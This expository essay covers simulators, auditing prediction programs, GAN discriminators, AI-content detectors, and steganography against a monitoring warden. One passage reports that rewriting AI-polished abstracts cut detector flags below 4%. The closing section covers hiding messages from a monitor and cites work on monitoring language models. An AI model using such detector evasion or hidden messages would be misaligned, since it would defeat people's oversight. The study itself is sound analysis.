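To see why the procedure always stops, write A(x, y) for the output of A on item x with label y, and let d(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which is 1, 0 or −1. If the label is 1 with probability q, then A outputs 1 with probability A(x, 0) + q·d(x). Replacing p(x) by g(x) changes this by (g(x) − p(x))·d(x). The advantage of A is the average of this change over all items, so

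E[(g − p)·d] > ε

Step 3 replaces p by p + εd. The average squared error of the guesses therefore falls by

E[(g − p)²] − E[(g − p − εd)²] = 2ε·E[(g − p)·d] − ε²·E[d²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε²

because d² is never more than 1. Keeping the guesses between 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further, since g lies in that range too. A guess of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so the squared error starts at 1/4 or less, and it can't fall below 0. There are therefore at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 at ε = 0.1 and 2,500 at ε = 0.01. In the example with the two age groups, the error fell from 0.065 to 0.025 and then to 0.005. (Dwork and colleagues move the guess by half the measured advantage instead of by ε, which guarantees a fall of at least 3ε²/4, or at most 33 corrections at ε = 0.1.)

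Each correction adds two runs of a test to the simulator, one for each label, and a little arithmetic. At ε = 0.1, the finished simulator runs tests of size s at most 50 times, however complicated g is.

The proof shows that a small simulator exists, but finding it can be hard, because step 2 may mean trying every test in the class. The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but the running time grows with the number of tests. Dwork and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, nobody can expect to do much better for an arbitrary class. The procedure becomes practical when the class is simple enough for a learning algorithm to search.

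### How a simulator can be wrong and still pass

The simulator may give many items a badly wrong probability. The lemma only guarantees that these errors cancel out on average in every test in the class, so no test can separate the items whose probability is too high from those whose probability is too low. But Trevisan and colleagues proved that when g takes only the values 0 and 1, no function in the class can predict g with an average error much below half the simulator's.

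The lemma also covers only short labels. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) describes an extension to labels of several bits, in which the simulator's size stays polynomial as long as the number of possible labels does. A 10-bit label has only 1,024 possible values, but a paragraph of text has far too many for the extension to provide a small simulator.

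A much cruder way to pass the tests for a source of long strings is to store many real samples in advance and output one of them at random. For any single test, a large enough random list gives almost the same rate of 1s as the source. Because the number of tests of size s is limited, one list can work for all of them, and its length needs to grow only polynomially with s and 1/ε. To rule out this kind of imitation, which never produces anything new, Trevisan and colleagues require the imitation to be as spread out as the source. If no n-bit string has a probability above 2ᵏ/2ⁿ in the source, the same must hold for the imitation. They proved that such a simulator exists, with a size that grows polynomially with 2ᵏ, so it is small only if the source is nearly as spread out as random bits.

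### The medical board

Dwork and colleagues used these ideas to give meaning to predictions about individuals. If a program gives a patient a 70% chance of living for five years, it is not obvious what would make that number right, because the patient lives those years only once. One can count how many similar patients survived if the patient's file records just a few facts, but not if it includes a whole genome, because then no other patient is similar.

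Their answer is to compare outcomes. A medical board wants to audit a program that predicts five-year survival. It receives the files of past patients, either with their real outcomes or with outcomes drawn from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a prediction of 0.7 appears as a survivor with probability 0.7. The program satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no test in the board's class has an advantage above ε. The board can have one of four access levels:

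- With no access, it sees only the patient's file and an outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
- With oracle access, it can ask for the program's prediction on any patient, real or invented.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

The no-access level is the setting of the regularity lemma. It is closely related to multi-accuracy, a standard from research on fair prediction. A program is multi-accurate for a collection of groups if, in each group, its average prediction is close to the fraction of people who survive. The corresponding test for a group such as smokers outputs 1 if the patient is a smoker who survived. Its advantage is the share of smokers among all patients multiplied by the gap between the program's average prediction for smokers and their survival rate. If smokers make up 10% of patients and the program overestimates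 their survival rate by 20 percentage points, the advantage is 0.02. A board that wants to protect small groups therefore needs a small ε.

Multi-accuracy allows errors that cancel within a group. Suppose a program predicts a 0.9 chance of survival for half the smokers and 0.1 for the rest, but only 10% of the first half survive and 90% of the second. The average prediction and the survival rate are both 50%, so the program is accurate for smokers as a group. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring that, among the members of each group who receive the prediction v, a fraction close to v survive. A board with sample access can detect the error with a test that outputs 1 for smokers who had the prediction 0.9 and survived. Among smokers, the test outputs 1 with probability 0.05 on real outcomes and 0.45 on outcomes drawn from the program's predictions. Dwork and colleagues proved that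 sample-access indistinguishability and multicalibration can each enforce the other when the collections of tests and groups are closely matched.

### What each access level costs

The same step-by-step construction works at all four levels. At the upper levels, the tests question the program while it is still being built, so in each round they question its current version. The true probabilities would pass at any level, so a test with a large advantage can always be used to move the program closer to them. The levels differ in how fast the program grows. In the table, s is the size of a test, q is the number of questions it asks, and d is the length of a patient's file in bits.

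| Access level | Related standard | Size of a program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Multi-accuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code access, with tests of polynomial size in the file and the code | | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

With sample access, a correction can reuse the prediction that the program has already computed, so it adds only about two runs of a test. With oracle access, the test inside each correction makes q queries, and the new program needs a copy of the old one for each query. It runs the test twice and also keeps the old prediction, so it contains 2q + 1 copies of its predecessor. With 10 queries and 25 corrections, the final program contains 21²⁵ copies of the first one, which is more than 10³³. With code access, the tests can grow as the program does, and each correction may raise the program's size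 to a fixed power. But the program can stay small if the board can process only a little of the code. If the tests' size grows no faster than roughly the square root of the code's length, a program of size O(s/ε⁴) is enough, where s is the part of a test's size that doesn't depend on the code.

Known constructions for strict forms of multicalibration are more complex than the table suggests. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) point out that the complexity of every known construction grows faster than 1/ε², and give 1/ε⁴ for one version of the definition.

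The bounds also apply to one file at a time, while a real board has many. By the hybrid argument, a program that must keep the advantage within 0.1 on batches of 1,000 files needs ε = 0.0001 on each file, which means up to 25 million corrections. With sample access, the program contains up to 50 million runs of tests, which is large but possible if the tests are small. With oracle access, the bound is far larger than any program that could exist.

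### Why auditors need to ask questions

If a board has neither oracle access nor code access, some program of moderate size will pass all its tests, no matter what determines survival. The board therefore can't rely on its tests to expose a program that is too simple to be right. Dwork and colleagues proved that such a program may not exist when the board has oracle access, assuming that a well-studied counting problem is hard.

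The problem is to count cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Counting the cliques of k points in a network of n points seems to take a number of steps that grows like n to some multiple of k. But it becomes much easier if you can ask how many smaller cliques there are. For example, you can count cliques of four by counting the triangles, or cliques of three, among each point's neighbours, adding up the results and dividing by 4, because each clique of four is counted once for each of its points. This takes only n questions about triangles.

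Now imagine a population in which every file describes a network. For some people the outcome depends on the number of triangles, for others on the number of cliques of four, and so on up to cliques of some large size. The board has one test for each clique size. To check an outcome that depends on cliques of four, it asks the program about triangles and combines the answers. The test is cheap because the program's own answers do most of the work. If the program passes the test on triangles, its answers about triangles are mostly right, which makes the test on cliques of four reliable, and the argument continues up to the largest size. So a program that passes every test must be able to count the largest cliques, which no fast program can do. (The full proof turns the counts into yes-or-no outcomes. It also replaces each question by several random-looking ones, since the program may be wrong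 about some networks.)

For networks of d points, the tests take roughly d³ steps. With a tolerance of 1/(100k), no program passes them in much less than d^(αk) steps, where α is some positive constant. With sample access, a program of size about 10⁴·k²·d³ would pass tests of the same size at the same tolerance. A slightly faster algorithm for counting cliques, like those recently discovered for 3SUM and shortest paths, would only make α smaller, and the proof works for any positive α. Dwork and colleagues also have a version with a milder assumption, but it requires a much smaller tolerance and outcomes that nobody could generate efficiently.

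They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the programs they audit, and they mention the risk scores that American courts use. The proof supports this by showing that querying sometimes lets an auditor with a fixed amount of computation reject a program that would have passed on its historical predictions alone. The outcomes in the proof are artificial, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with real risk scores.

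The timing of the questions also matters. Suppose an auditor can question a program for a day, then loses access and keeps only a page of notes for judging the case files that arrive later. Each possible page of notes defines a fixed test that needs only sample access. A program that passes all these tests also passes the auditor's, so the day of questions doesn't help the auditor catch it. The extra power of oracle access comes from asking about cases related to the one under review.

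### Simulators that pass tests larger than themselves

The simulator in the regularity lemma is larger than the tests it passes, and Trevisan and colleagues argued that this is unavoidable. They fix the simulator's size, s, and pick g at random from a family of functions that are somewhat harder to compute. These functions look so random that, with high probability, no simulator of size s agrees with g on more than about 55% of items. But g has a size of only s times a polynomial in n, so a test slightly larger than g can compute g(x) and compare it with the label. The two always match on real labels and match at most about 55% of the time on the simulator's, so the test's advantage is at least about 0.45.

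Dwork and Tankala noticed that this argument chooses the size before the target. If the target comes first, one can look for a size that suits it. They call the result a supersimulator, and restate it in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026), where they use it to characterise the properties of an unknown function that small tests can check from a few samples:

for every g with values 0 and 1, every k and every ε > 0, there is a size s between n and n^(k^(O(1/ε²))) and a simulator of size at most s such that no test of size up to sᵏ has an advantage above ε.

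The construction is the same as before, except that the class of tests grows with the simulator. It starts with the guess 1/2 and a size of about n, and searches for a test of size up to nᵏ with an advantage above ε. If it finds one, it uses that test to correct the simulator, whose size becomes about nᵏ. The next search then covers tests of size up to about (nᵏ)ᵏ. Each correction still reduces the squared error by at least ε², so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. After the last one, no test of size up to about the kth power of the simulator's size has an advantage above ε.

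The function in the earlier impossibility argument is no exception. Although it defeats every simulator of size s, a somewhat larger simulator can compute it exactly. Another impossibility argument, from 2018, concerns simulators that use the tests only as building blocks, without relying on their internal structure. Such a simulator must use the tests on the order of 1/ε² times. A supersimulator can meet this requirement and still be smaller than the tests it finally passes, because its building blocks come from earlier rounds and are much smaller than those tests.

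For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala put the upper limit on s at n^(10³⁰⁰). Counting at most 25 corrections lowers the exponent to about 100²⁵ = 10⁵⁰, but a plain table of all the values of g, with about 2ⁿ entries, would still be smaller unless the items were more than 10⁵² bits long. With these numbers, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing for any real file that a table couldn't provide. The bound is much smaller for a weaker requirement, such as passing tests of size s² with ε = 0.25, which takes at most four corrections and a size of roughly n¹⁶. For files of 1,000 bits that is 10⁴⁸, which is still impossible to build but far below the table's 10³⁰¹ entries.

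The idea behind the proof may be more useful than its numbers. As a model grows, its accuracy can improve by a large amount only a few times, so at some sizes even a much larger test must reveal little to correct. Dwork and Tankala mention a similar result for neural networks. A network with the lowest possible squared error for its size is automatically multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes.

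A test that is larger than the simulator can contain a copy of it and compute its predictions without being given them. A supersimulator passes such larger tests, so it also passes tests that use its predictions or its answers to a limited number of questions. This result was already implicit in the work on outcome indistinguishability, where tests with code access have to be large enough to read the code.

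### A prediction that nobody can refute

Suppose half the patients are certain to live for five years and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can tell from a patient's file which half they belong to. A program that predicts 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, so the construction stops before its first correction. Access to the program doesn't help the board either, since the board already knows that it always answers 1/2.

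Pseudorandom functions provide a simple example. Suppose such a function computes each patient's outcome, a single bit, from the patient's file and a secret key. To anyone without the key, the outcomes look like coin tosses. Someone with the key can predict every real outcome, and can test the program by checking outcomes against those predictions. Real outcomes always match and the program's match half the time, so the test has an advantage of 1/2 on a single file.

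The program is as wrong about each patient as a prediction of 1/2 can be, but no efficient observer without the key can show it. Dwork and colleagues call the prediction the best computationally feasible understanding of the patients. They also write that looking for the true laws behind the data is futile, because no efficient analyst can refute the simpler random model. The random model is good enough for some purposes. A doctor limited to efficient calculations from the files would get the same average results, up to a negligible difference, whether the patients' fates were fixed or random.

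Passing every test in a class is evidence about what that class of observers can detect, but it doesn't establish that a prediction is true, because whether a patient will survive doesn't depend on who is testing the prediction. If a probability were true whenever no feasible observation could refute it, the same prediction about the same patients would be true for the doctor and false for someone with the key. It would also become false for the doctor on the day the key leaked, without any change in the patients.

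Weather forecasting is a more extreme case. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Sandroni about tests that compare a series of forecasts with the actual weather. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be likely to pass such a test, whatever those probabilities were, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it with at least the same probability.

A new measurement, such as a quick blood test, might separate the patients who will live from those who will die, even if no amount of computation on the old files could. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding such results to the files and continuing the corrections from the current predictions. Each correction still removes at least ε² of the squared error, measured against the probabilities that the fullest files would give. At ε = 0.1, there can be at most 25 corrections in total, however many measurements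 doctors add.

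## What has a generator learned when its discriminator is satisfied?

A prediction can pass every efficient test and still be wrong about each patient. A similar problem can arise in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one neural network, the generator, to produce imitations that another, the discriminator, cannot tell from real samples. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, and for several years it produced the most realistic artificial images. They proved that if a generator satisfies an unlimited discriminator, its output matches the distribution of the real data exactly. But every real discriminator has limits, and a generator can satisfy one while producing only a small part of the variety in the data.

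### The game

The generator turns random numbers into items such as images. The discriminator takes an item x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which should be high if x is real. Training alternates between the two networks, as Manisha and Gujar (2018) explain in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a review of the theory:

1. Give the discriminator some real items and some generated ones, and adjust it to raise D on the real items and lower it on the generated ones.
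2. Adjust the generator to raise D on the items it produces.
3. Repeat until the discriminator does no better than guessing.

Both steps use the same quantity, which the discriminator's training increases and the generator's training decreases:

V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

V is 0 for a discriminator that is always right and certain, and 2 · log ½, or about −1.386, for one that always answers 1/2. The generator never receives a real image. It learns only from how the discriminator's output would change if the generated pixels changed. This signal is weak early in training, when the fakes are easy to spot, so in practice the generator is trained to increase log D(x) on generated items instead of decreasing log(1 − D(x)).

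### The best possible discriminator

Let p(x) be the probability of item x in the real data and q(x) its probability from the generator. An unlimited discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every item. Item x contributes p · log D + q · log(1 − D) to V, and the slope of this expression is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting the slope to zero gives the best choice:

D\*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If a fair coin decides whether an item comes from the data or the generator, D\*(x) is the probability that x is real. Answering "real" whenever D\*(x) is above 1/2 distinguishes the two sources with an advantage equal to the total variation distance between them.

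Putting D\* back into V gives

V = −log 4 + 2 · JS(p, q)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is half of E_p[log(2p/(p+q))] plus half of E_q[log(2q/(p+q))]. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. The generator can therefore push V down to −log 4 ≈ −1.386 only by making q equal to p.

This conclusion assumes the discriminator can choose any function. In the earlier three-bit example, suppose the real data are the strings with an even number of ones and the generator outputs all eight strings equally often. D\* is then 2/3 on even strings and 0 on odd ones, so V is −0.955 and training would continue. But a discriminator that sees only two of the bits can't do better than output 1/2 for every string, so training would stop even though half of the generator's strings never occur in the data.

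Manisha and Gujar list other gaps in the 2014 analysis. It gives no estimate of how large the networks must be and no bound on the number of rounds or the amount of training data. It also assumes that the discriminator reaches its best setting in every round, which would take too long.

### What a limited discriminator misses

A discriminator that outputs 0.7 can act as a distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The difference between its average outputs on two sources is then its advantage. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, defined the distance between sources A and B for a class F of discriminators as the largest such difference:

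d_F(A, B) = max over D in F of | E_A[D] − E_B[D] |

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance. If F contains every function whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between items, it is the Wasserstein distance, which is small when slightly shifting the items of one source would produce the other. If F contains the neural networks with at most n parameters, Arora and colleagues call it the neural net distance. A GAN can reduce only this last kind of distance, because its discriminator is a network of limited size.

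They proved that a short list of samples can satisfy such a discriminator. Draw m random samples from any source, and let a generator output items from this list, each equally often. With near certainty, the generator is within a neural net distance of ε from the source if

m ≥ c · n · log(Ln/ε) / ε²

where c is a fixed constant and L measures how sharply a discriminator's output responds to its parameters.

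Arora and colleagues note that this resembles the result of Trevisan and colleagues that one stored list can work for a limited number of tests. Here the discriminator's n parameters have infinitely many settings, but similar settings give nearly equal outputs, so checking a grid of roughly (L/ε)ⁿ settings is enough. For each setting on the grid, the average output on the list is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most the number of settings times that probability, and this product becomes tiny once m is a few times n · log(L/ε)/ε².

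For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 100 million. Leaving aside the constant and the logarithm, a generator that produces only 100 million different faces could satisfy every discriminator of that size, although the variety of possible faces is practically unlimited. Training the discriminator on more images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

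They also proved that a mixture of about n · log(n/ε)/ε² generators can satisfy all discriminators with n parameters, whatever the real data are, as long as each generator can concentrate its output on any single item. They suggested that if the human visual cortex resembles a network of moderate size, a generator could produce pictures that look real to people without learning the true distribution.

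### Why a larger discriminator is not always better

A large enough discriminator would detect the missing faces. But GAN training uses a finite set of real images, and a discriminator of unlimited size could memorise them all and label everything else as fake. It would then reject a perfect generator's images because they are new, while accepting exact copies of the training images.

Arora and colleagues showed this with random points in a space of d dimensions, nearly all of them about one unit from the centre. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between this source and any finite sample from it is log 2, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 for any sample whose size is polynomial in d. A genuine sample is therefore very different from its source by both of these measures, but not by the neural net distance, because small networks can't memorise the sample.

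Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, studied two requirements for the class of discriminators: it should be large enough that only identical sources have distance zero, and small enough that results on the training data carry over to new data. They found that even networks with a single neuron meet the first requirement, because weighted sums of single neurons can approximate any continuous function. If two sources have the same average for every neuron, they have the same average for every weighted sum, and so they are identical.

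This is compatible with the result about short lists because the distance can be positive and still too small to notice. Suppose a weighted sum of single neurons separates two sources perfectly, and the absolute values of the weights add up to 10,000. Then some neuron must have an advantage of at least 1/10,000, but possibly not much more. Distinguishing such a small difference from chance takes on the order of 100 million samples. A larger network can compute the whole sum and has the full advantage on every sample, but it needs more data to avoid memorising.

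### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

Do real GANs leave out as much as the theory allows? Nobody can list all the images a generator might produce, but Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a way to estimate their number:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and check whether any are duplicates.
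4. Repeat with new batches.

If a generator produces N images equally often, a batch of s images contains about s²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The chance of at least one duplicate is therefore about

1 − exp(−s²/2N)

With 365 possible birthdays, the probability that at least two people in a group share one passes one half at 23 people. As a rule of thumb, if batches of s images contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator can produce about s² different images.

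Arora and Zhang tested generators trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard design called DCGAN, half the batches of 400 faces contained a near-duplicate, so they estimated that it could produce fewer than 400² = 160,000 different faces. The exact formula gives about 115,000. It also predicts duplicates in 83% of batches of 640, and they found them in 90%. A version with a mixture of three generators did no better. A design called ALI reached a similar rate of duplicates only in batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. Another generator, trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, produced duplicates in batches of only 50 cars or 50 frogs, but took batches of 500 to do so for aeroplanes.

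The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so comparing generated images with the training set, a common check at the time, would have missed the problem. When Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator, the variety of faces at first grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, as the theory suggests, and then levelled off. They call the experiment crude because they changed nothing else. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports about 60,000 distinct faces for a generator trained on 20,000 images, using face-recognition software to find the duplicates.

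The test's estimate of N can be far too low if a generator produces one image too often. A generator that produced one face 10% of the time and otherwise had endless variety would usually repeat that face within 20 images. Producing one face that often would still be a serious fault.

A discriminator that judges one image at a time can't run the birthday test, because finding a duplicate requires comparing images. The hybrid argument limits the advantage on a batch of s images to sε. For a list of n/ε² images, the test needs batches of about √n/ε, which makes this limit about √n. This is far above 1, the largest possible advantage, so the limit doesn't rule out the test's success.

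### Generators that no practical discriminator can fault

A generator that stores a list needs more memory than the discriminator has parameters. But in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that if local pseudorandom generators exist, even a discriminator much larger than the generator can fail to detect a serious difference between the generator's output and the target distribution. In a local generator, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. The proof assumes that some such generator stretches m random bits into at least mᶜ bits, for some c > 1, and that no polynomial-size circuit has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing its output from random bits. Goldreich proposed a candidate that computes each output bit by applying the same simple rule to a few randomly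 chosen seed bits. Several broad families of attack provably fail against it, but nobody has proved it secure.

The theorem covers discriminators of a very common type, ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Their size, depth, numerical precision and steepness may all grow polynomially with m, where steepness is how fast the output can change with the input. The target can be any source that a small network H of fixed depth produces from uniform random numbers, provided that no list of 2ᵐ items comes close to it. Chen and colleagues argue that realistic image distributions are varied enough to meet this last condition. They build a generator for the target as follows:

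1. Turn the random input into m bits.
2. Stretch these with the local pseudorandom generator.
3. Combine the resulting bits into numbers between 0 and 1.
4. Run H on these numbers.

If a discriminator could tell the results from the target, then running H and then the discriminator would tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, which contradicts the assumption. So every discriminator in the class has a negligible advantage. Yet the construction has only 2ᵐ seeds, apart from some smoothing between them, so its outputs remain a constant Wasserstein distance from the target.

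The generator has a fixed depth and is simpler than many of the discriminators it defeats. The result assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so more data or better training could not remove the problem. The birthday test doesn't help, because with m = 128 it would need about 2⁶⁴ images. In an experiment, a discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish the output of Goldreich's candidate pseudorandom generator from random bits.

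The theorem shows that such generators exist, but not that GAN training ever finds one. These generators also differ in practice from a short list. A film studio that orders a million faces from a DCGAN will notice the repetition. With the generator of Chen and colleagues, any efficient use of the images turns out as it would with the real source, and only an observer outside the class could detect what is missing.

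Proving that a particular generator satisfies its discriminators is also hard. Chen and colleagues showed that an unconditional proof, even for networks of fixed depth only slightly larger than the data, would separate two circuit classes that complexity theorists had long failed to separate.

### From discriminators to detectors

Most newer image generators, such as diffusion models, don't need a discriminator. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Since the developers know what noise they added, they don't need a second network to judge the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, turns from GANs to diffusion models in its section "From Generative Games to Learned Transport".

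Discriminators are now often used after generation, as detectors of AI-made content. A GAN trains its discriminator against one generator, whereas a detector must also classify images from generators that were not in its training data. Several recent studies have tested people and machines on the same images.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 1,667 adults and 19 AI models that can read images could tell real portrait photographs from AI versions of the same people. Everyone saw four labelled examples and then judged one portrait at a time. Adults in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time, and adults in their sixties 65.9%. The best models of June 2026 matched the younger adults, and gpt-5.6-sol, released in July, reached 92.8%. The table gives the advantages calculated from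 the published rates.

| Observer | AI portraits recognised | Real photographs called AI | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.70 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 0.86 |
| claude-fable-5 | 100% | 22.7% | 0.77 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| llama-4-maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 0.17 |

Claude-fable-5 separated the two kinds of portrait better than any other observer, but it called too many of them AI. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is chance, it scored 3.4, against 3.1 for gpt-5.6-sol and about 2.4 for young adults. Under the scale's usual assumptions, a neutral threshold would have raised its accuracy from 88.6% to about 96%. An observer's answers can therefore understate the information it has. The models were also less consistent than this table suggests. When the researchers changed the labelled examples, about a quarter of the answers changed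 at least once, partly because of random variation between runs.

Viewing conditions matter for people too. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the survey that supplied the human results, found that participants using a computer did 3.65 percentage points better than those on a phone. The choice of images can matter much more. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), which used images selected to be difficult, 165 people were right only 54% of the time.

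Models did much worse on photographs of the kind people submit as evidence, such as dented cars and spoiled food. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 imitations from six generators. The 136 human participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but no better than chance on the two strongest generators. Four AI models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from one of those generators. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of ten such fakes would still be 46% if detections were independent.

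The four models tended to make the same mistakes, which were only weakly related to people's mistakes. Adding a human reviewer to a model should therefore help more than adding another similar model, at least for images on which people do better than chance. Tan and colleagues recommend that courts combine human reviewers and models with records of where an image came from, which can provide information missing from the image.

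Specially trained detectors can spot AI-generated images far more accurately than people, then fail when someone forwards the images. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 detectors, 10 general AI models and 192 people. The detectors had trained on images from the same collection as the test images, and the best was right 89.6% of the time. People initially scored 65.1% on everyday scenes and 54.5% on subjects such as war and disasters. But a detector called SAFE caught 98.3% of the original fakes and only 0.9% after the images had passed through messaging apps and social media. Another, DIRE, was unaffected by this but dropped from 89.7% to 1.4% when the researchers printed or displayed the images and then scanned or photographed them. People also got worse on altered images, but after a few labelled examples their overall scores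 rose to 73.3% and 64.5%.

One reason for such failures is that a detector may rely on a trace unrelated to the image's content. An AI model that edits part of a photograph can also leave faint changes everywhere else. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes a test that removed these changes, so that the edited image differed from the original only inside the edited area. Removing the changes lowered the share of edited images that 153 people recognised from 63.8% to 56.2%, although the changes were supposed to be imperceptible. The participants wrongly flagged 28.4% of real images, so their advantage fell from 0.35 to 0.28.

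### What a text detector's score means

When a detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated", Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the number could mean several things. It might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks artificial. Even if it is a probability, it depends on how common AI essays are. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of human and AI essays would output 0.98 for a text that is 49 times as likely to come from the AI. If only one essay in ten comes from an AI, the correct probability for the same text is about 84%.

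Detectors can also differ in what they detect. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), two detectors caught 72.0% and 72.7% of texts written entirely by AI. On texts that a person and a model wrote together, one caught 94% and the other 34%.

A detector may be used on writers unlike those it was trained on. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors flagged as AI-written an average of 61.3% of English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. Those detectors are now old, but the problem persists in some languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. The detector gave a random machine-written passage a higher score than a random human one only 29% of the time, so reversing its scores would have made it a better detector.

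Human readers differ just as widely. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which accuracy was 50–52% in six experiments with AI-written self-descriptions, but people who use language models for writing every day recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Warning people that they might encounter AI also helps. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which participants recognised an AI chat partner 85% of the time when warned and 52% when not.

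Someone who wants to avoid detection can restart the GAN game against a finished detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on academic abstracts that a language model had polished. On abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. After a program rewrote the polished versions to sound more human, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

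## To whom is a hidden message undetectable?

Detectors of AI text look for traces that nobody left on purpose, whereas steganography deliberately hides a message in something that looks ordinary, such as a letter or a photograph. Encryption makes a message unreadable, while steganography is meant to conceal that there is a message at all. Its security therefore depends on whether an observer can tell a source whose texts carry hidden messages from one whose texts don't. The intended recipient must be able to find the message, so it can be undetectable only to other observers.

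### The prisoners and the warden

The usual illustration is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in the early 1980s. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) describes two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who can communicate only through a channel that a warden, Eve, monitors. They want to plan an escape, so they have to hide their messages in innocent-looking letters. Alice and Bob share a secret key that Eve doesn't have, but she knows what innocent letters look like.

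In 1998 Christian Cachin treated Eve's task as a statistical test. Let C(x) be the probability of text x among innocent letters and S(x) its probability among letters with a hidden message. The relative entropy between the two is

D(C ‖ S) = Σₓ C(x) · log( C(x) / S(x) )

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In Cachin's definition, which *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates, a scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy is below ε, and perfectly secure if the distributions are identical.

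A small ε limits every warden, even one with unlimited computing power, because the total variation distance is at most √(ε/2) (with natural logarithms). Suppose half of all innocent letters begin with "Dear", 60% of letters with a hidden message do, and the letters are otherwise alike. The relative entropy is then about 0.0204, which limits the distance to at most 0.101; the actual distance is 0.1. If half the letters carry a hidden message, Eve can be right at most 55% of the time. The share of innocent letters she flags and the share of hidden messages she misses add up to at least 0.9.

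The limit is stricter if Eve refuses to flag any innocent letter. The texts she lets through then have probability 1 among innocent letters and some probability β among letters with hidden messages. Grouping texts together can't increase the relative entropy, so log(1/β) is at most ε, and β is at least e^(−ε). With ε = 0.0204, she misses at least about 98% of the hidden messages. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) puts the two distributions in the opposite order. Eve then misses every hidden message, because any text that contains one must also be a possible innocent letter.

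More letters help Eve unless the scheme is perfectly secure. The relative entropies of independent letters add up, so 50 letters from the same prisoner give 1.02, and the bound allows her to be right up to 86% of the time. She would be right about 76% of the time just by counting how many begin with "Dear". According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Cachin also had a looser requirement for long texts, which is that the relative entropy divided by the length N must tend to zero. A total that grows like √N meets this requirement, but the resulting bound eventually puts no useful limit on a warden who reads everything.

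With perfect security, more letters don't help Eve at all. Bob can still read the messages because he has the key.

### Wardens with limited computing power

In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn replaced the unlimited warden with an efficient one. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, summarise their definition. The warden W chooses messages to hide and gets texts back from a closed box. Either the box hides the messages, or it ignores them and returns innocent texts. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient W,

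| Pr(W outputs 1 when the box hides messages) − Pr(W outputs 1 when it doesn't) |

is negligible in the length of the key. This warden has more access than Eve, since she can choose the messages and ask for many texts, but less computing power.

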